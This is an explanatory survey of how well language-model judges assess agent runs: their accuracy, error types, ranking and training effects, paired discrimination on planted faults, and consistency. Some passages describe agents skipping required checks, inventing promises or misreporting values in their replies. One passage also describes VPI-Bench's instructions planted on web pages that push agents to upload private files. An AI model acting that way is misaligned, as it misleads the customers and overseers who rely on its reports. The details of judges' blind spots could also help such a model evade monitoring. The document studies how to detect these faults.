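Judges with similar accuracy could make very different mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 80.1% of the time with the method from SPA-Bench, a phone benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 79.0% with the method from AndroidArena, another phone benchmark. The Qwen judge passed 40% of the failed runs and rejected only 2% of the successful ones, while the Claude judge passed 7% of the failed runs and rejected 33% of the successful ones. The Qwen judge would therefore be a poor choice for catching failures, and the Claude judge would make a good agent look much worse than it was.

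To find out why judges failed, the researchers examined runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged when using the same model. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs, including 30 false rejections. A common cause was relying on the last screenshot when the agent had completed the task earlier. Qwen had 78, including 71 false acceptances. It often missed a condition in the request, such as that a parking lot had to be the nearest one, or accepted a partly finished task.

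Both models sometimes passed a run because the screen looked right, without checking the answer. Judges that can inspect the environment, like those in *AJ-Bench*, might avoid some of these mistakes.

The judging method also affects how strict a model is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 33% of successful runs as failures with AndroidArena's method, which relies mainly on text, but only 13% with a version of AgentRewardBench's method. It also marked more of the failed runs as successful with the second method, 13% compared with 7%.

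### What judge errors do to rankings and training

The mobile study also measured how these mistakes affect comparisons between agents. It ranked 24 entries by success rate, each entry being one agent's results on one benchmark. Replacing the human labels with a judge's verdicts moved some entries by up to 13 places. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.97 for the best judges and 0.69 for the worst.

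A lenient judge can rank agents well if it is about equally lenient with all of them. The Qwen judge that passed 40% of failed runs misestimated success rates by 17 points on average, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ranking. Across the 30 judges, precision had no relationship with ranking quality, but F1, which combines precision and recall into one score, predicted ranking quality well.

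These correlations may overstate how well judges would rank a leaderboard whose top agents differ by only two or three percentage points. The entries' success rates ranged from 14% to 89% according to the human labels, and entries that far apart are easy to rank.

The researchers then trained a phone agent with each of four reward sources. On easy tasks, the agent's best success rate was 54.6% with rewards from a rule-based checker, 45.4% with GPT-5-mini as the judge, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. The same checker scored the trained agents, which gave an advantage to the agent trained on its rewards.

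GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate as judges on these tasks, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%. This suggests that false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do, since they reward the agent for failing. The evidence is weak, though, because the agents trained with the two judges ended training with the same success rate on the full set of tasks. The researchers call the result suggestive.

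### Tool workflows and individual steps

*AgentJudgeBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests judges on 3,808 workflows in which some tool calls depend on the results of others. For example, an agent might look up a customer number, use it to find an invoice, and then use the invoice to fill in a payment. Five models produced the workflows, and six judges assessed them. *AgentJudgeBench* compares the judges' verdicts with a programmatic reference and includes a separate study with human labels.

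The judges' agreement with the labels fell as tasks became harder, and it fell 1.5 times as fast when they had no correct answer to refer to. On hard tasks without a reference answer, all six judges scored between 77% and 82%, regardless of size. The paper describes this as a structural ceiling that larger models alone cannot overcome.

Six models are weak evidence for a claim about all larger ones. The ceiling also depended partly on the prompt when weaker models had produced the workflows, and giving judges a rubric improved agreement by up to 6.5 points in some cases.

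The labels may also contribute to the ceiling. When judges had the correct answer, QwQ-32B had the highest agreement with the programmatic reference, but GPT-OSS-120B had the highest agreement with people. If the program rejects workflows that people would accept, judges will lose points for correctly accepting them.

Having the correct answer sometimes lowered agreement, by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's explanation is that these judges relied too heavily on that answer. For example, they may have faulted workflows that reached the right result in a different way.

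*OSWorld-Pro* has much more detailed labels. Annotators spent over 5,000 hours on 305 long computer tasks. For each step, they recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same steps independently before giving feedback, so the judges can be compared with a human score.

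The judges were three sizes of GPT-5.6. Each received a whole run in a single request, which could include hundreds of screenshots. The researchers also tried Claude, Gemini and open models, but the requests failed because they exceeded limits on size, number of images or length of text.

The scores below are macro-F1 scores for the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common answer.

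| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge did nearly as well as people at recognising completed subgoals, but much worse at recognising impossible ones, such as selecting a menu option that does not exist. People marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 5.1% for the judge. Turning reasoning off raised the same model's rate to 9.7%. Scores on later questions slightly overstate the judge's accuracy, because they exclude steps where it had already answered an earlier question wrongly.

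These weaknesses matter less when the judge assesses a finished run. Its estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by 7 points on average, compared with 4 for people. But a judge that monitors an agent during a run has to detect when the agent is stuck, and the judge was least accurate at assessing feasibility and progress.

### Small checks on a paper's own judge

Researchers who use a judge as part of a larger study may check it on only about 100 runs. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructions planted on web pages could make agents do things like upload private files. Three models read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had attempted the planted task and whether it had completed it. On 100 randomly chosen records, the majority vote matched the human labels 98 times for attempts and 95 times for completions. GPT-4o alone matched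 them 97 and 95 times, so voting produced only one more match in total.

These judges had an easier job than WebJudge, which had to work out whether an agent had met every condition in a user's request. Their prompt described the planted task, so they only had to look for particular actions, such as deleting a file.

The mix of runs may also have raised the measured accuracy. In the main experiments, agents limited to a web browser attempted the planted task at least 94% of the time on three of the five sites. A judge that always answered "attempted" would be right at least that often on those runs.

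*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to reward an agent during training. The judge decided whether the agent's answer was complete and correct, whether its claims matched the tool results, and whether those results contained enough evidence. On 100 runs with human labels, it was right 89, 83 and 81 times respectively. A smaller model was right 89, 76 and 78 times.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable enough for training. However, the agent gets the full reward only if all three answers are yes, so it matters how often the judge gets all three right. It could do so in 53 to 81 runs out of 100, depending on how its mistakes overlap, or in about 60 if they are independent. Some wrong combinations of answers lead to the same reward as the right one, but the training signal could still be noisy.

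Both checks give a single accuracy figure for each question, so they do not show whether the judge tends to be too lenient or too strict. Samples of 100 also give imprecise estimates. If a judge is right 95 times out of 100, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 89% and 98%.

In the table, a dash means that the main result does not separate the two kinds of error.

| Test | Material and labels | Judges | Agreement with labels | False acceptances | False rejections |
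|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 web runs, labelled by experts | 12 judges; errors are for the most precise | — | 30% of passes | 17% of successes |
| Xue and colleagues | Six agents on 300 web tasks, at least two people per run | WebJudge | About 85% | — | — |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 931 phone runs, two to four people per run | 30 judges | 76–91% | 6–40% of failures | 2–38% of successes |
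| *AgentJudgeBench* | 3,808 tool workflows, programmatic reference and a human study | Six judges | 77–82% on hard tasks without the correct answer | — | — |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | 305 long computer tasks, annotator and reviewer | Three sizes of GPT-5.6; result is for the best | 94% of subgoal outcomes | — | — |
| *StructAgent* | 150 web runs, human labels | One judge modelled on WebJudge | 86% | 7 of 150 runs | 14 of 150 runs |
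| Cao and colleagues | 100 records of attacked agents, human labels | Vote of three models | 98% for attempts, 95% for completions | — | — |
| Yue and colleagues | 100 tool-use runs, human labels | Qwen3-235B | 81–89%, depending on the question | — | — |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the variation comes from the share of runs that failed. The mobile study tested a version of AgentRewardBench's method with Qwen2.5-VL, from the same model family that Lù and colleagues had used. The judge's precision was 79.9% on phone runs and 64.3% on web runs, so it looks much less capable on the web.

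But 53% of the phone runs were successful. The judge passed 95.3% of those and about 26.9% of the failures. If only 30% of the runs had been successful and the judge had made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would have been

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.953}{0.30 \times 0.953 + 0.70 \times 0.269} \approx 0.60$$

A lower success rate could therefore explain the whole difference, even if the judge was just as good on the web.

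The effect of task difficulty on a judge's accuracy is also hard to isolate. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge had a precision of 94.6% on WorkArena, a set of basic office tasks, and 63.0% on WorkArena++, which combines such tasks into longer ones. The judge may well have made more errors on the harder tasks, but agents also tend to fail more often on them, which lowers precision even when the judge's error rates stay the same.

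Long runs create a different problem, because designers may have to leave out screenshots or shrink them until details are lost. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the simple judge normally received every one. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time on the phone runs with 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution, but only 86.6% of the time with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth.

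Changing what a judge sees can also affect one kind of error more than the other. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini no view of the final page, its precision was 60.7% and its recall was 73.9%. Adding the page's accessibility tree raised recall to 86.1% but precision only to 61.5%. The judge passed more of the successful runs, but almost the same share of its passes were wrong. None of these scores measures whether a judge identified the actual fault in a run. That requires a measure such as paired discrimination.

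Human disagreement also limits how accurate a judge can appear. Two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs that Lù and colleagues had labelled twice, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time in the mobile study. If each person independently makes a mistake with probability $e$, two people agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement of 88.4% then implies that $e$ is about 6%, so one person would be right about 94% of the time. The best phone judge, at 90.9%, was about 3 points lower. But this calculation overestimates people's accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes on the same confusing runs.

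Finally, most of these results are for models that their developers have since replaced. Lù and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.6 judges in *OSWorld-Pro* are the most recent, but OpenAI has since released a newer flagship model.

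The 70% precision from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, but a newer model is not always a better judge. With the same prompt on the training experiment's tasks, GPT-5.2 was right 88.8% of the time, while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini was right 92.2%. A developer who upgrades a judge's model still needs to check the new verdicts against human labels.

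## Can a judge score well without seeing the fault?

A judge can flag a faulty run without noticing the fault. If it objects to a third of all the runs it reads, it will probably object to about a third of the faulty ones too, and those objections will count toward its recall on faults. To tell detection from chance, a tester has to know whether the judge would have flagged the same run with the fault removed.

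Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, made that comparison possible by building both versions of each run, one correct and one with a single planted fault.

### A support desk with planted faults

The setting is a simulated support desk for an online retailer. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent must verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item and check whether the order is eligible. It then refunds exactly the authorised amount, or escalates the case if the order isn't eligible, and replies to the customer. Some orders qualify for a full refund, some qualify for a refund minus a restocking fee, and others don't qualify, for instance because the refund window has closed or the order belongs to someone else.

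The agent that produces the correct runs is a fixed script, so it always follows the procedure. The simulated payment tool is designed to refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility, as a real payment service would. An agent can therefore skip the check and still pay the right amount.

A program makes each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the edited actions, so every tool result is a real response from the simulation. There are six kinds of fault.

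| Fault | What the agent does | Is the refund or escalation still right? | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund is due | No |
| Ignored result | Checks eligibility, then refunds more than the authorised amount | No | No |
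| Early stop | Sends a holding message without refunding or escalating | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a claim to the reply that nothing in the run supports | Yes | Yes |

The test set has 400 trajectories, made up of 100 clean runs and 50 runs with each kind of fault. Nobody had to label them by hand, because the program recorded which fault it inserted and where.

Mohammadi tested two small open models as judges, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (14B) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (8B). One version of the 14B judge read only the request and the final reply. Another read every step, with instructions to check each one against the procedure. The 8B judge received the same input and instructions as the second version.

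### Why a skipped check is invisible in the reply

Suppose a customer is due a full refund of €120. In the clean run, the agent confirms eligibility, issues the refund and tells the customer. In the faulty run, it skips the eligibility check but issues the same refund and sends the same reply. A judge that reads only the request and the reply receives identical text in both runs.

In general, let $\tau$ be a faulty trajectory, $\tau_0$ the clean run it came from, and $V$ the judge's view. For any judge whose verdict depends only on its view,

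$$V(\tau) = V(\tau_0) \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \tau) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \tau_0)$$

A more capable model cannot get around this, although a judge with tools could, by looking up whether the check took place.

Four kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged, so a judge that reads only the reply can't see them. Yet the reply-only judge flagged 34% of the wrong-tool faults, 34% of the invented arguments, 74% of the skipped checks and 76% of the ignored results. Someone who saw only the last two figures would think it detected about three quarters of the improper refunds.

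### Paired discrimination

Paired discrimination corrects for this by subtracting the judge's flag rate on the matching clean runs from its flag rate on the faulty ones. Over $n$ pairs,

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

where $b_{10}$ is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and $b_{01}$ is the number in which it flags only the clean one. A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean run scores 1. A judge that flags both equally often scores 0, whether it flags all of them or none.

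For skipped checks, the first round of tests included 34 complete pairs, 17 with a full refund due and 17 with a restocking fee. The reply-only judge flagged 13 of the clean full refunds and 10 of the clean refunds with a fee. It gave the same verdicts on the faulty versions, so

$$\Delta = \frac{23}{34} - \frac{23}{34} = 0$$

The judge's recall on these pairs is 68%, but none of that comes from detecting the fault. The result was the same for the other three kinds of fault. Across all 151 pairs with an unchanged reply, the judge gave the clean and faulty runs identical verdicts, stated confidence and written rationales.

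Recall ranged from 34% to 76% across the kinds of fault because of where the program planted them. The judge often objected to refunds, even correct ones, but it flagged none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Skipped checks and ignored results occur only when a refund is due, so the judge's recall on them was high. Its recall was lower on the other two kinds of fault, which occur in every scenario, including those whose clean runs it never flagged.

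Splitting faults by severity doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of serious faults (those that led to a wrong refund or escalation) and 45% of the others, but more than half of its flags on serious faults were for runs whose reply was identical to the clean version. When each faulty run is paired with its clean version, the two rates drop to 39% and 5%, and all the remaining flags are for early stops and invented promises.

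Recall can also change when detection doesn't. Mohammadi later reran the same prompt and model on a newer version of the serving software. Recall on the four kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%, while $\Delta$ stayed at zero.

### Two judges that read every step

The 14B judge that checked each step flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination on those faults was 1. It also caught 48 of the 50 early stops.

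The judge flagged only 9 of 50 invented promises. The program had used four sentences for these. The judge flagged the one about a €10 voucher all 8 times it appeared, but the other three only once between them in 42 runs. In one of the runs it missed, the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though the record doesn't mention one. The judge went through the six steps, found them all correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

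The judge's rationales mention the reply in 39 of the 41 misses, so it had not simply overlooked the replies. In at least 11 misses, the rationales mention the invented content and accept it. The judge had read every step, so it had the evidence it needed to reject these claims, but it rarely compared them with the steps. On invented promises its paired discrimination was 0.18, barely above the reply-only judge's 0.16, and a majority vote over three verdicts didn't help.

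The 8B judge's verdicts are useless, but this shows only in its results on the clean runs, all of which it flagged. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs overall, so its recall on faults was 99%, higher than the 14B judge's 86%. Its F1 score was 0.85, about what a program that flagged everything would get on a test set where three quarters of the runs are faulty.

The 8B judge named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. It could often find a real fault, but it also reported faults in runs that had none. Mohammadi tried only one prompt with this model, so a different prompt might have produced better verdicts.

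| Judge | Recall on faults | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination | Precision if 5% of runs are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, reads only the request and reply | 61% | 33 of 100 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 14B, checks each step | 86% | 0 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.55 to 1.00 |
| 8B, checks each step | 99% | 100 of 100 | −0.01 | 0.05 |

### When only 5% of runs are faulty

At this fault rate, 500 of 10,000 runs would be faulty. The reply-only judge would flag about 307 of those and 3,135 clean runs, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

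The 14B judge that checks each step would flag about 428 of the faulty runs. If it never flagged a clean run, every flag would be correct, but seeing no flags in 100 clean runs is not enough to establish that. If the judge's true rate of false rejections is $f$, the chance of that result is $(1-f)^{100}$, which falls to 2.5% when $f$ is about 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $f$. At that rate, the judge would also flag about 344 clean runs, and its precision would be 0.55.

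Given these results, the judge could therefore waste almost none of a reviewer's time or nearly half of it. By the same calculation, a tester would need about 740 clean runs without a flag to lower the upper limit to 0.5%, which would put precision at about 0.90 or higher. Even then, the estimate assumes that faults in real use are as easy to catch as the planted ones.

### The view and the instructions

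The two 14B judges differed in both input and task. To separate the effects, Mohammadi ran the same model with all four combinations. The figures below are paired discrimination on the 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Reads every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Asking a judge to check steps it can't see achieves nothing. (The −0.01 comes from a single pair on which the model gave different verdicts to identical text.) But the instructions matter when the judge can see the steps. When it read every step but had to report only problems with the reply, it still flagged all 100 skipped checks and ignored results, but it flagged 32 of the 50 invented arguments and only 6 of the 50 wrong-tool faults. A developer who supplies the full record but asks only whether the answer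 was good could miss many faults of these last two kinds.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) used the same method to test which parts of the record matter. Its agents retrieve information and place orders in simulated patient records, and the planted faults include tenfold dose errors, actions on the wrong patient and skipped laboratory checks. Six open models judged 416 faulty runs made from 193 correct ones. Most of the correct runs came from language-model agents, so they are more realistic than Mohammadi's scripted runs.

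With each row of the table, the judge sees more. The figures are averages over the six judges, all instructed to check each step.

| What the judge reads | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Adds the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Adds the responses from the patient records | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
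| Adds the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges were much better at catching faults and at not flagging correct runs when they could see the responses from the patient records. For example, to catch a misreported laboratory value, a judge needs the real value. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced paired discrimination on misreported values by 0.18.

Misreported values were the hardest faults to catch, even with the full record. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for verdicts that a run was safe. In nine of them, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the patient's record but still passed the run. The judge also sometimes had the relevant facts about the invented promises in Mohammadi's study but did not treat the contradiction as a fault.

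Medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma adapted for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose Gemma of the same size missed none.

Judges did have one clear advantage over the benchmark's own grader. With the full record, they flagged 95% of the 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check, all of which the grader accepted. False alarms would still be a problem in ordinary use. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the strongest judge's flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, and 25% if 1% were.

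### Matched tests with newer models and other tasks

Mohammadi's two models date from 2024. Current models are far more capable, but they still can't recover information that the view leaves out. Zhu and Pu (2026) found this in *TelemetrySuffBench*, which tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In their simulated runs, one component selects the wrong record, later steps faithfully update it, and a final check fails. They made pairs of faulty runs that differed in which component had introduced the mistake.

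With the full record, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each identified the step where the mistake began in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max did so in 33.8%. Zhu and Pu then cut the record down to the kind of information standard monitoring tools keep. All five models still detected almost every failure, because the failed final check remained visible, but none found the original mistake more than 0.5% of the time.

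Some of the models also gave answers that the evidence couldn't support. When two runs with different origins looked identical, the models should have reported that the evidence was insufficient. With the basic instructions and the more detailed of the two views in which such runs looked identical, Claude Opus 5 instead named a single origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them.

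*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) compared matched faulty and clean plans before execution. It found that judges reviewing more actions at once rejected more plans of both kinds and became worse at telling faulty plans from clean ones.

A judge can also score about zero because the developer gives it a misleading standard. *CARGO* (Chhabra, Patel and Medrano, 2026) studied judges that compare a support assistant's answer with a reference answer written for a different customer's case. A correct answer should follow the same procedure as the reference but contain different case numbers and dates. The standard judge penalised all 50 such answers, and its score, the rate of justified penalties minus the rate of unjustified ones, was about zero.

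Chhabra and colleagues then told the judge to use the reference only as an example of the procedure and to check facts against the customer's own case. The unjustified penalties on those 50 answers disappeared, and the score rose to 0.58. But the judge had become too lenient about procedure, catching only 20% of the answers that got it wrong.

The judge in these tests assesses each run or answer separately, as it would in ordinary use. *BabelJudge* (2026) instead shows a judge a correct trajectory beside a damaged copy and has it pick the better one. This tests whether the judge can recognise a difference, but a judge that always picked correctly could still flag every clean run when assessing runs one at a time.

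### Planted faults and real ones

Faults that leave the result intact are common outside these test sets. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes on a customer-service benchmark. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports process errors in 36.9% of successful runs by research agents.

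But a real agent that skips a step will rarely write exactly the reply it would have written if it had completed the step. When Mohammadi had the 14B model act as the support agent in 60 cases, none of its replies matched the script's word for word. In 75 of the planted faults, the agent also refunds the full order total while its reply gives the lower authorised amount. Real faults may lack this clue, since the 14B model reported the amount it had actually refunded in all 20 of its refund replies.

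The zero for faults the judge can't see follows from the definition, so it holds for any model. The other figures come from one author's study of a single simulated support desk and could be quite different elsewhere. Ghafouri's results support the general pattern, but they also come from one author and one simulated environment.

The 60 cases give some reason to doubt that the step-checking judge's near-perfect scores would hold for real faults. A rule-based checker, which could not detect wrong-tool faults or invented promises, found 13 faulty runs among them, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of testing. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4 of those 47. In the seven faulty runs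 that the step-checking judge missed, the agent had looked up the order, stopped and written a reply that read as if the issue were resolved. The planted early stops, by contrast, all ended with a message promising to get back to the customer.

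## How consistent are a judge's verdicts?

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict each time it reads the same run, even if that verdict is wrong. Mohammadi's 8B judge flagged all 100 clean runs, so its verdicts on those runs were consistent but wrong.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder version of this among 21 judges of chatbot answers. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their own verdicts, with reliability scores above 0.95, yet both clearly favoured answers shown in one position. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, and that rerunning a judge mostly gave a more precise estimate of its biased score.

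Inconsistency does guarantee some errors, though. If a judge passes an agent's run once and fails it once, one of those verdicts must be wrong. A judge whose two verdicts on the same run differ 10% of the time therefore has an average error rate of at least 5%.

### Flip rate and agreement beyond chance

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that reverse when something that should not matter changes. In a repeat-run test, nothing changes except that the judge runs again. Suppose a judge reads the same 100 trajectories twice:

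| | Second time: pass | Second time: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time: pass | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First time: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge's two verdicts differ on 12 of the 100 runs, so the flip rate is 12% and the agreement is 88%. Agreement is high mainly because the judge passes nearly every run. Of the 10 runs it failed the first time, it failed only 4 the second time.

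Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If a judge passes 90% of runs, two unrelated sets of its verdicts would agree on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them. A judge that agrees with itself on 88% of runs therefore has a kappa of $\kappa = (0.88 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.33$. With the same self-agreement but only half the runs passed, kappa would be 0.76. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works for more than two sets of verdicts. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

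Researchers also use kappa to compare judges with people. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human preferences 84.9% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, but with a kappa of only 0.511. Much of the gap probably arises because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance would have to produce 69% agreement to explain all of it, which is implausible for labels they describe as balanced between two answers and a tie.

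Papers define flip rates differently, so comparing them requires care. One definition is the share of verdict pairs that disagree, and another is the share of verdicts that differ from the majority. If a judge passes a run 7 times out of 10, the flip rate is 47% under the first definition (21 of 45 pairs) and 30% under the second.

### Running the same judge again

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. At temperature 0 it should always pick the most likely one, so the same input should give the same verdict, but often it doesn't. Servers process requests in batches, which can change how numbers are rounded, and some models route text through different parts of the network depending on what else is in the batch. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

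*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) treats these mechanisms as likely causes but did not test them. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on chatbot answers at temperature 0. When the judges compared two answers, the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts on the same comparison, ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was 4.9% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the comparisons, and on the rest, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

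Newer models' scores also vary between runs. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three LLM judges each score 15 law-exam answers three times at temperature 0. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the runs agree perfectly, was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Verdicts vary more at higher temperatures. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions. At temperature 1, 13.6% of verdicts across both models differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Lowering the temperature to 0 cut this rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

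Much of this noise cancels out in a benchmark average. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models in its top three and top five in every run. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs, because several models were nearly tied.

Errors in a goal check don't average out, because a single verdict decides whether a payment goes through. Retries make an error more likely. If a judge passes a particular bad action one time in ten by chance, and the agent proposes it three times, the probability that it gets through at least once is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%.

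### Repeat runs on agent trajectories

Zhang, Arvin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Agent Assessment Frameworks*, tested how consistently LLMs judge two Amazon agents that answer questions about supply-chain data. They saved records of 20 test cases per agent so that only the assessment could vary. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3 32B then judged each case five times on several criteria.

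The researchers compared three software frameworks. Strands Evals gives the judge the full record of the run, PromptFoo gives it the agent's answer and some added context, and Agenta compares text by fixed rules without a language model. In a second test, they measured how well all three detected faults in 72 labelled cases, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in Strands Evals and PromptFoo.

| Framework | Same verdict all five times | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged |
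|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Evals | 82% | 30 of 33 | 4 of 39 |
| PromptFoo | 92% | 29 of 33 | 19 of 39 |
| Agenta | 100% | 33 of 33 | 39 of 39 |

The most consistent framework was useless, because it flagged every case. The least consistent was the best at telling faulty cases from sound ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper evaluation produces more variation, but temperature could account for some or all of the gap. Strands Evals ran at each model's default temperature, while PromptFoo ran the Claude models at temperature 0.

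Consistency also depended heavily on what the judge had to assess. With the full record, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same verdict all five times in every case when assessing whether the agent's claims matched its data, but in only 80% to 85% of cases when assessing style. For Qwen3 32B, the style figure was 15% to 25%. These judges give a score from 0 to 1 and pass anything above 0.5, so a small change in a score near 0.5 can reverse the verdict. Zhang and colleagues advise against letting such judges block or approve software releases automatically, but consider them useful for finding patterns across many cases.

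*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents notice risks and act safely, found somewhat more consistent verdicts. It ran each of three judges three times at temperature 0 on 243 samples. A judge's three verdicts all matched in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question. These figures are close to the 87.5% for Gemini on chatbot answers, although verdicts are more likely to differ at least once over ten runs than over three or five.

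### The order of two candidates

A judge comparing two candidates may favour one because of its position. This bias does not arise when a judge assesses a single trajectory, but some training methods depend on comparisons. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents by having a judge compare pairs of trajectories for the same task and rewarding the agent for those the judge preferred. In one training run they analysed, the judge preferred the first trajectory about 60% of the time and the second about 40%.

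Agarwal and colleagues randomised the order of the trajectories, so neither had an advantage on average. This doesn't remove the noise, because when two trajectories are equally good, the one that happens to come first is still more likely to earn the reward.

Norman and colleagues measure this bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. On that scale, the judge in the training run scored 0.10. On chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038, GPT-5.4 0.083 and Qwen 3 8B 0.192. Recent models generally did better than small, cheap ones, but DeepSeek V3.2 still scored 0.094.

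A judge can have a low overall bias score and still change many of its verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. Suppose its choice changes in 40 of 100 pairs. If it picks whichever answer comes first in 20 of them and whichever comes second in the other 20, its overall bias is zero. A tester therefore also needs to measure how often the verdict changes. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that this happened for 25% to 50% of pairs.

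### Length and wording

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that judges favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between a difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge).

Ayyagari's results suggest that answer length can still affect some verdicts. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, all three judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. When he counted only questions where both models' answers were close in length to a fixed reference answer, the judges Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Claude Opus 4.5. This restriction also changed the mix of questions, so length may not be the whole explanation.

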